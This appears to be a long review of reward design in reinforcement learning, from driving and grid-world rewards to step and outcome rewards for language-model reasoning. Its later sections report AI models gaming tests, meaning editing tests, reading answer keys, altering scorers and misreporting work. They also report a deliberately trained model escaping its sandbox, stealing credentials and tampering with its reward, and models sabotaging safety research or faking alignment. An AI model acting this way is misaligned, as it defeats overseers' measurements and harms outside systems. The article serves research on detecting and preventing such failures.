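Of the 10 papers studied closely, 8 used shaping, and none of those 8 separated the shaping reward from the task's own reward or discussed whether shaping changed which policy was best. Many of the shaping rewards encouraged habits that are usually good, such as staying in lane. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

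### How much risk a reward accepts

To test whether a reward function ranks outcomes in the right order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts almost nothing for collision damage. They estimate that on a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes earns 501 points and the parked car earns 0.

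Even a reward that prefers the parked car to a certain crash may accept too much risk. Let S be the return for a successful drive, C for a crash and I for staying parked. If a share p of drives succeed and the rest crash, driving is worth pS + (1 − p)C. Setting this equal to I gives

p/(1 − p) = (I − C)/(S − I)

The left side is the number of successful drives per crash at which driving and staying parked are equally good. In Knox and colleagues' illustration, S = 10, I = −5 and C = −10. The ratio is 5/15, or one success for every three crashes, so driving earns more reward on average than staying parked whenever more than a quarter of drives succeed. If a full drive is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash at the break-even ratio.

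One published reward function for crossing intersections subtracted 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for reaching the other side. The estimated returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. An agent that crashes once for about every five successful crossings, or once every 0.11 km, therefore scores about the same as one that always waits.

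Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a crash every 1.02 km was acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. At 20 metres per crossing, matching those drivers would take about 100,000 successful crossings per crash, so the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

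These figures depend on guesses about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But the gap is too large for errors in those guesses to explain. A more serious objection is that a huge penalty can teach a clumsy agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its full value as the agent improves.

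Rewarding partial success also causes problems. If a taxi earns reward for the share of the route it completes, always stopping halfway earns the same reward as completing half the trips and cancelling the rest, though Knox and colleagues much prefer the second.

### What thirty experts got wrong

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, more than half of them PhD students, designed rewards for an agent in a small simulated grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the run's 200 steps as possible without hunger.

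Each expert had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of one point for every step without hunger would have expressed the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added shaping. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 made the right policy optimal when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

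The main cause was that experts ranked the states by how good they seemed and gave better states higher rewards. In all, 83% described doing this, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One expert assigned these values:

- neither hungry nor thirsty: 1
- hungry only: 0.3
- thirsty only: −0.35
- both: −1

The best policy under this ranking is to stay at the water and never eat, although the ranking looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the agent earns about 2.7 points on the way there and 10 at the food before it gets thirsty, then loses 9 on the way back. The trip averages roughly 0.13 points per step (3.7 points over 28 steps), even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way there. Staying at the water and drinking when thirsty earns about 0.18 per step.

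Another expert recognised that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty could keep it at the water. The expert's final reward function still gave 0.5 points for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether the experts had *overfitted* their rewards, that is, tuned them to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. They used three standard algorithms to retest every reward from the 22 experts who had tried several and whose final choice worked in the easier layout. Fifteen of these experts (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, an agent trained with the rejected reward averaged 28 steps per run without hunger, compared with 0.2 for one trained with the final reward.

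The 68% figure may overstate the problem, because "clearly better" meant only four more steps per run and a reward had three chances to fail. Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a larger experiment. They trained agents with 5,196 rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, then compared how the rewards ranked at each using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07, so a reward's rank at one discount factor barely predicted its rank at the other.

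### Checking a reward before training

In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox writes that reward design has no best practices yet. The most powerful check he knows is to compare the reward's ranking of whole runs with a person's. Combined with the tests for loops, lingering and quitting from earlier sections, this gives a procedure that a designer can follow before training anything:

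1. Write down several whole runs and rank them. Include success, doing nothing, giving up and a serious accident.
2. Calculate the return of each run and compare the two rankings. Include gambles, such as a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of an accident.
3. Look for cycles with a positive total reward.
4. Compare finishing with waiting and quitting, especially when the goal is far away.
5. Repeat the calculations with other discount factors.

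Suppose the delivery robot can also switch itself off. Switching off or hitting a person ends the run, which otherwise lasts at most 200 steps. The designer assigns 100 points for a delivery, 10 for each pick-up, −1 for every step and −50 for hitting a person. The table lists six runs from best to worst in the owner's opinion, with the two that waste 200 steps tied. The returns are undiscounted.

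| Run | Faulty reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 6 steps | 104 | 294 |
| Delivers in 120 steps, in a larger building | −10 | 180 |
| Switches itself off at once | −1 | −1 |
| Does nothing for 200 steps | −200 | −200 |
| Lifts and drops the parcel until time runs out | 790 | −200 |
| Hits a person on the fourth step, carrying the parcel | −44 | −3,000,004 |

The robot gains 8 points each time it lifts and drops the parcel, so the designer removes the pick-up reward. If learning is then too slow, the designer can restore that reward as a potential-based bonus. Knox recommends keeping shaping in a separate function so the designer can still measure how well the agent does on the task's own reward.

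In the larger building, the robot scores higher by switching itself off than by making the delivery. A delivery can take up to 200 steps, so it has to be worth more than 200 points, and the designer chooses 300.

The faulty reward also makes hitting a person better than standing still for 200 steps. If the alternative is switching off, the risk formula gives (−1 + 44)/(104 + 1) = 0.41, so the robot would accept more than two collisions per delivery. Suppose the owner will tolerate at most one collision per 10,000 deliveries. A six-step delivery is now worth 295 points more than switching off, so the penalty has to be 10,000 × 295, or roughly 3 million points.

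The corrected reward ranks the runs as the owner does, but discounting can still change that ranking. At γ = 0.99, the 120-step delivery is worth about 21 points, so the robot makes the delivery. At γ = 0.9, it is worth −10, so the robot switches itself off. Knox advises designers not to discount when they judge a task that ends, and to treat the learning algorithm's discount factor as a separate setting. He also suggests converting that setting into time. At ten steps per second, an agent with γ = 0.99 values a reward 23 seconds away at a tenth of its full value, so a crash a minute away has almost no effect on what it does.

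Designers also need to know whether and how the training program changes their rewards. Some programs clip rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, this robot's penalty for hitting a person is no larger than its penalty for taking a step.

### Scoring the ranking and choosing the weights

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. With a small adjustment for ties, the robot's faulty reward scores 0.28 and the corrected one scores 1.

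In a test of the score, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. However, the ranking they used came from the task's own measure of success, so it had none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

A reward function can also score high despite a dangerous error. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' examples, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward ranks the other five pairs correctly and scores 0.67, but its one error leads the car to drive despite a 10% chance of crashing.

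Weights are hard to choose by hand when a reward has many terms. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a method for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds a way to measure each objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds. Finally, the designer repeatedly judges which of two invented trips is better, and a program chooses each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. The method is so far theoretical, and it assumes that a weighted sum can express what the person wants.

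All these methods cover only the runs that somebody thinks to compare. Alice, who didn't expect lava, wouldn't have put a drive through lava on her list. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages bad behaviour. It suggests programs that generate critical traffic situations as a possible first step towards automatic checks.

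### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now take over much of the trial and error. In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which gives a language model a description of the task and information about the environment and has it write several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains an agent with each one and keeps the reward whose agent scores best on the task. The model then gets information about how the parts of that reward changed during training and uses it to revise the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates one round with a simulated robot that has to press a button. Across eight rewards, the robot's success rate ranged from 0% to 89%.

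Later systems differ mainly in how they compare and select reward functions. REvolve (2025) keeps a population of them and can use human preferences to choose among them. CARD (2025) screens each new reward function before training by checking that it ranks successful earlier runs above failed ones, much like the second step of the procedure above. RDA (2026) uses a model to rate how fully the agent completed the task, based on images of the agent.

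*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that rewards from such systems typically far outperform human-written ones. In its comparison of six systems with the same amount of training, REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. Extra rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the models mainly adjusted the weights, as the driving researchers had done by hand.

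Agents with high scores sometimes behaved badly. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers rated videos of the agents and judged all 9 unnatural. Some flailed wildly instead of walking or crawling normally. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

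The benchmarks cause some of these problems. The researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these programs earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the trained policies. A system that selects rewards by such a score will favour the same faults. Judging behaviour from images is also limited, because a camera can't show how hard a robot is pressing. In some clips the camera angle hid the result, but the image model rated them anyway, and the researchers noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves.

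Automated reward design therefore repeats at least two human errors, optimising an incomplete measure of success and relying on trial and error. It could also overfit, since testing every reward with the same learning algorithm cannot reveal that a reward works only with that algorithm. These experiments evaluated the trained agents rather than the reasoning behind each reward, so they do not show whether language models also fail to account for the fact that rewards accumulate.

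### Should reward design be a field of its own?

Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers neglect the reward function, even though it affects an agent's behaviour more than any other part. For example, changing the sign of a board-game program's reward would make it superhuman at losing. He estimates that a 300-page textbook spends a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximising it. Knox and colleagues make a similar complaint about Sutton and Barto's book, where they found only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no measure of performance is available.

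Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents much more capable than a delivery robot. He points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. The checking procedure can expose this problem but can't solve it, because when a reward depends on what people see, a well-hidden failure earns the same reward as a success.

In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on the agent's visible behaviour or the state of the world. These include both state rewards and action rewards. He expects all such rewards to eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. As an alternative, he suggests studying human social instincts, which he thinks reward people partly for what they are thinking. For example, a person can feel pride just by imagining a friend's approval. Byrnes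 has hypotheses about how this works in the brain but no finished design for an AI.

Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Some commenters objected that people start with years of experience of the world, and that more than a century of work has adapted roads and vehicles to human abilities. One concluded that reward functions matter but probably don't explain most of the difference. Another agreed that the field of reward function design is missing and saw the same gap in work on language models, where researchers mostly study the effects of existing training instead of trying different reward functions.

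Knox also wants more research on reward design, but with a more immediate aim. He calls for tested best practices and tools for finding faults. He also wants researchers to identify the tasks for which designers shouldn't use a reward, because it could cause dangerous behaviour and nobody can fix it.

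## Language models: rewarding steps and rewarding end states

Developers who use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and operate software must also choose what to reward. When a model solves a maths problem in ten lines, a *step reward* scores each line, while an *outcome reward* checks only the final answer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus every line so far, the action is the next line, and the transition adds that line to the text.

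A step reward is an action reward, and an outcome reward is roughly a state reward. The correspondence is only approximate because the state contains everything the model has written, so a reward on the text so far can depend on any earlier action, just as the delivery robot's reward could depend on its last move once the state recorded it. The final answer is also part of the text, so checking it doesn't measure anything in the outside world.

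A check on something the model has changed, such as an airline's booking records, is closer to a state reward. It gives the same result whether a model or a clerk moved the passenger to a later flight. Tests of a program fall in between, because the model wrote the program but the tests depend on what the program does when it runs.

### Early comparisons

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using school maths problems. The two groups of models got about the same number of answers right, but the models trained with step feedback made fewer mistakes in their reasoning.

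In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues published a dataset in which people had judged whether individual steps of solutions were correct. They used such judgments to train a *process reward model*, a second network that scores each step. This network was better at picking the best of many solutions to the same problem than one trained only on final answers.

Choosing among finished solutions demands less of a scorer than training a model does, because the model that wrote the solutions had no chance to adapt to the scorer. During training, the model writes thousands of solutions and learns to write more of whatever scores well, including text that the scorer overrates.

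### Padding the solution

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested step rewards in training a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned a score of at most 1 from the process reward model.

The model learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers". The first five lines scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, a total of 4.78, which is nearly as much as a correct answer earns. Later lines contained a single word or an emoji. These scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but even at 0.13, 39 of them are worth more than a correct answer. The whole solution earned 146.42 points.

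This works like a reward loop, although no state repeats because the text only grows. The scorer rewards each new step whether or not the solution needs it.

Gao and colleagues' labelling method helps to explain why. They had another model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A useless line rarely prevents this, so it usually counts as correct. The test is also lenient, since a step from which each attempt has a 20% chance of success has an 83% chance of being labelled correct. The labels therefore measure whether the solution can still succeed, which is closer to judging the state than judging the action.

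The table shows the share of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, that the model solved after training with different rewards.

| Reward in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
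| Correct answer, with both changes to the step scores | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got even worse later.

A fixed penalty for each step didn't reliably solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues added useless or repeated lines to correct solutions, the padded versions could still score higher than the originals. The penalty has to exceed the score of every useless line, just as the step penalty had to cancel the bonus in the four-state row.

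*Clipping* removes the gain from extra steps altogether. The designer picks a threshold η and replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, all five opening lines above earn 0, and a line that scored 0.13 earns −0.77. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding cannot raise the total.

The other fix, which Gao and colleagues call *Delta*, replaces each step's score with the difference between that score and the next one. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets 0 because the answer check already covers it. For example, if a solution's four steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, the new rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.96 and 0, which add up to 0.98. The step rewards always add up to the first step's score, however many steps the model adds.

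The scores in between cancel, as they do with potential functions. But this total depends on the model's first step, whereas a potential-based bonus has the same total for every policy. If a correct answer earns 5 points, a first step that scores 0.5 higher adds as much expected reward as raising the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. Delta therefore limits the damage from a bad scorer but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

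Both fixes mostly prevented harm. Gao and colleagues trained six models with the fixes combined and compared them with models trained on correct answers alone. When each model gave its single most likely solution, the models trained with the fixes scored between 0.4 percentage points lower and 0.9 points higher on MATH.

### Adding scores or taking the lowest

Cheng and colleagues blame the padding on the addition of step scores. They give an example in which a model wrote three lines of preparation and then a six-line solution with mistakes in it. Working back from the totals they report, the steps scored:

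- preparation: 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, a total of 2.71
- solution: 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, a total of −0.17

The whole response earned 2.54 points, less than the 2.71 it would have earned by stopping after the preparation. Training on the sum made the preparation more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so models learned to think about the problem without solving it.

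Cheng and colleagues instead score a response by its worst step. Let w be the position of the worst step. The return from step t is then

G = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. In practice, the method uses a weighted sum that gives lower scores much more weight. With the setting used in training, the worst step in the example gets 82% of the weight, and the response earns about −0.66 points instead of 2.54.

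They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five sets of maths problems before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had dropped to around 30%. With the lowest score used instead of the sum, the model reached 49.3% using only step rewards. Training on final answers alone gave 48.3% and took roughly three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

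Taking the minimum also has a weakness, because a response can avoid a low score by leaving out everything difficult. In the example, stopping after the preparation would have earned 0.75, the lowest of its three scores, while attempting the problem earned a negative reward. After about 270 training steps, the models began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or empty ones. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads each step without knowing whether more will follow.

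The best remedy they found was to add an outcome reward for some of the problems. They used step rewards for all 8,000 problems and supplied correct answers for about 800 of them. Training remained stable, and the average rose to 53.3%. The other two models they tested also did best with this combination.

A badly chosen point of comparison led to another exploit. Training usually judges a response by how much better it does than other responses to the same question. One way of calculating this difference penalised responses with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

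Checking answers doesn't rule out bad solutions. In one run with both kinds of reward, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, so they passed the answer check. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the outcome reward from responses that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect.

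An outcome reward can't distinguish sound solutions from correct answers reached through faulty logic, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among the common forms of reward hacking. *Posterior-GRPO*, a method for training models to write code, makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

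### Rewarding progress

A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change in the chance of success:

progress = (chance of a correct answer after the step) − (chance before it)

In one example, a step from a promising partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a less promising one raises it by 0.20. Ranking the steps by the chance of success afterwards can favour the harmful step because it started from a better position, whereas ranking them by progress, meaning the change in that chance, favours the helpful one.

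Another model was rewarded for the chance of success after each step instead of the change in that chance, and it learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If a capable solver has a 90% chance of success both before and after the problem is restated, the restatement earns 0.9 under this reward and nothing under a reward for the change. In one published example, the model restated the problem, said it would substitute the values and simplify, and gave −2 as the value of an expression that equals −12.

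The chance of success depends on the *prover*, which is Setlur and colleagues' term for the solver that finishes the solution. If the prover is the model in training, the progress reward produces the same update as the outcome reward alone. A prover that is too weak nearly always fails, and one that is too strong nearly always succeeds, so in both cases the chance hardly changes from step to step.

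A simple way to get a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of K succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of finishing correctly after a good step and a 5% chance after a poor one. The table shows how well different provers distinguish the two steps.

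| Attempts | Chance after the good step | Chance after the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In the experiments on choosing among partial solutions, four attempts worked best. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both the 2-billion-parameter and the 9-billion-parameter model. A prover can therefore help train a model stronger than itself.

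Models trained with added progress rewards were more than 7% more accurate than those trained with an outcome reward alone, and they needed about one-sixth of the training data to reach the same accuracy. Setlur and colleagues note that earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

### How close progress is to a potential function

Setlur and colleagues present their reward as a kind of potential function. Let Φ(s) be the prover's chance of success from the text so far. Progress is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential-based bonus without discounting. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to

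Φ(finished solution) − Φ(question)

Once the model has given its answer, the chance of success is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total bonus is therefore the outcome reward minus a number that depends only on the question. Padding can't raise this total, and a correct answer always earns 1 point more than a wrong answer to the same question.

This means the full sum contains no information about a solution except whether its answer is right. The benefit comes from how the method assigns credit. In the update that Setlur and colleagues use, each step gets credit for the final outcome and for its own progress, but not for the progress of later steps. A good step can therefore earn a reward even if the model later makes a mistake and gets the answer wrong. The outcome reward alone would penalize every step in that solution.

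But assigning credit this way no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. If the model tries an unusual method that it could complete but the prover couldn't, the prover's chance of success falls and the step counts as negative progress. MONA has a similar drawback, because an overseer may disapprove of a good plan it doesn't understand.

The reward also depends on another network's estimate of the prover's chance of success rather than the true chance, and a model can exploit errors in that estimate. Process reward models that predict correctness have the same problem, but rewarding changes in the estimate at least means that repeating a line earns little if the estimate stays the same.

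### Checking the final database

For agents that use software, the outcome is often a change in stored data. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records only through a fixed set of tools. At the end of a conversation, the agent earns

r = r(action) × r(output)

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent gave the customer all the necessary information. An agent that changes the right booking but doesn't tell the customer the refund amount they asked about gets 0.

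According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It checks the agent's replies for required pieces of text. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the designers wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome is correct under the company's rules. Without this restriction, comparing the final database with a single correct version would fail agents that found another acceptable solution.

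This rewards the end state, like rewarding a vacuum cleaner for a clean floor at the end of its run, so it doesn't discourage an agent from repeatedly cancelling and restoring the same order. An agent can also change a booking without asking the customer to confirm and still end with the correct database. The text check passes a reply that contains the right amount even if it also contains a wrong one.

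*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares how several benchmarks measure success. AppWorld, in which agents write programs to operate simulated apps, tests whether the agent completed the task and whether it made unintended changes. These tests address the problem of the vase in the robot's path, at least for records in the simulation. ToolSandbox also checks milestones along the way and lists events that must not happen. An agent could fail for sending a forbidden message even if the final data were correct, so ToolSandbox combines rewards for states with rules about actions.

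### Passing tests without doing the task

A database that the agent can change only through fixed tools is fairly hard to fake. Coding agents often have more freedom, and some can read or change the program that scores them. A high score may then reflect a corrupted measurement, as it does when a robot covers its camera.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times higher, which implies about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. In some cases the model found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and in others it changed how the program compared or scored results.

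The model could see the entire scoring program in RE-Bench tasks, but usually not in HCAST tasks. METR suggests this as one reason for the difference in detected cheating, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. METR searched for cheating with different methods on the two sets and thinks it may have missed many cases.

The model received no reward during these tests, and METR takes its behaviour as evidence of what it had learned in training. After the model produced one cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

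Telling it not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
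| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per instruction, a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points is only two or three runs, so these figures don't show that any of the instructions helped or harmed.

### Tests that honest work can't pass

A clever solution is often hard to distinguish from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by changing tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 2, while a test passes only if it returns 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any program that passed had to violate them.

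They made two sets of impossible tasks, one from short programming problems and the other from bugs in real software projects. When they changed one test to expect a wrong result, GPT-5, the best-performing model they tested, passed 2.9% of the short problems and 76% of the bug-fixing tasks. When they added a contradictory test instead, it passed 54% of the bug-fixing tasks.

Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others recognised particular tests and returned the expected results, or changed how the program compared values. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

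The next table shows how much the rate depended on the setting. All of these tasks contained contradictory tests.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, told to implement the function and pass the tests | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, told to stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% | 33% |
| Bug fixing, told to stop and explain if a test is wrong | 54% | 49% |
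| Bug fixing, with a way to end the run and ask for a person | 9% | 12% |

These instructions helped more than METR's did, perhaps because they told the model what to do instead of cheating. An agent with ten attempts and no way to report a faulty test has few options besides cheating. However, the option to stop was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1, and cheating rates stayed high on the bug-fixing tasks even with the strict instructions.

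Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored most of their performance on those tasks, though agents could still recognise the tests. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in the transcripts, the models detected 86–89% of it on short problems but only 42–65% on bug-fixing tasks.

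The cheating rates in these experiments are useful for comparing instructions and levels of access, because each condition uses the same tasks. They don't apply to ordinary coding, because every task was impossible to pass honestly.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still reward hack, at high rates in some settings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on most attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks. Rogero also collects results from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Transluce, a research organisation. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives another METR figure.

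The last row of the table comes from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.

| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early MirrorCode tasks | Attempts that included reward hacking | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro bug-fixing tasks | Successful runs that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
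| Agents on METR's hardest tasks | Successful runs that involved cheating | 16% |
| Coding agents in real use | Sessions with severe misreporting or evasion of monitoring | nearly 2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, in training | Episodes with attempts to bypass network restrictions for a shortcut | about 0.05% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the denominators and the definitions of cheating differ. Counting only successful runs can make cheating look more common, since cheating is often why a run succeeded. The training figure covers only one kind of shortcut, and only about a fifth of the attempts to use it worked. Cursor used another model to judge 731 runs, so its 63% also depends on how that model classified them.

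In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set of software tasks. Because of the cheating, METR concluded that the results did not reliably measure what the model could do.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, a test of long coding projects, more capable models did less reward hacking. Rogero thinks the evidence is clearer that models are cheating in more sophisticated ways. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

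Rogero also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on whether trained agents seek reward. The researchers tested a version of o3 in cases where what it had learned about people's preferences conflicted with what it had learned about the grader's. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as training progressed. This supports Christiano's argument that training favours reward seeking, at least for one model in a test designed to separate the two motives.

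### How reward hacking affected other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests and found that learning to cheat also changed the models' behaviour in other situations. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Some also pretended to share their developers' aims.

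Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A test that used only casual chats could therefore have missed it.

The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the developers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the harmful behaviour didn't spread in the same way. One explanation is that cheating with permission no longer teaches the model to act against its developers' wishes. Rogero notes that the method has known gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

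Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on evaluations, including one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the prompts in another replication.

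Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that reward hacking was acceptable, so that developers wouldn't need to add a prompt to later training. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models trained to cheat without them, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

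In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at Anthropic on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

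Unlike the models in the 2025 study, this one showed no sign of sabotaging research. It misbehaved when doing so could earn a high score and otherwise appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues therefore describe it as seeking reward within the current task, with no evidence that it sought reward beyond that. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to the real security incidents of 2026. Because they deliberately trained their model on exploitable tasks, their results show only that this is plausible.

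They recommend searching training environments for exploits, monitoring what models do in them, and using inoculation prompts in case some cheating still occurs. METR had suggested in 2025 that developers use monitors to find and fix faulty scoring instead of penalising the model for cheating they detect, since penalties can teach it to cheat less visibly. Qi and colleagues found it hard to identify even this model as misaligned using ordinary behavioural tests, because many of those tests had no grader for it to satisfy.
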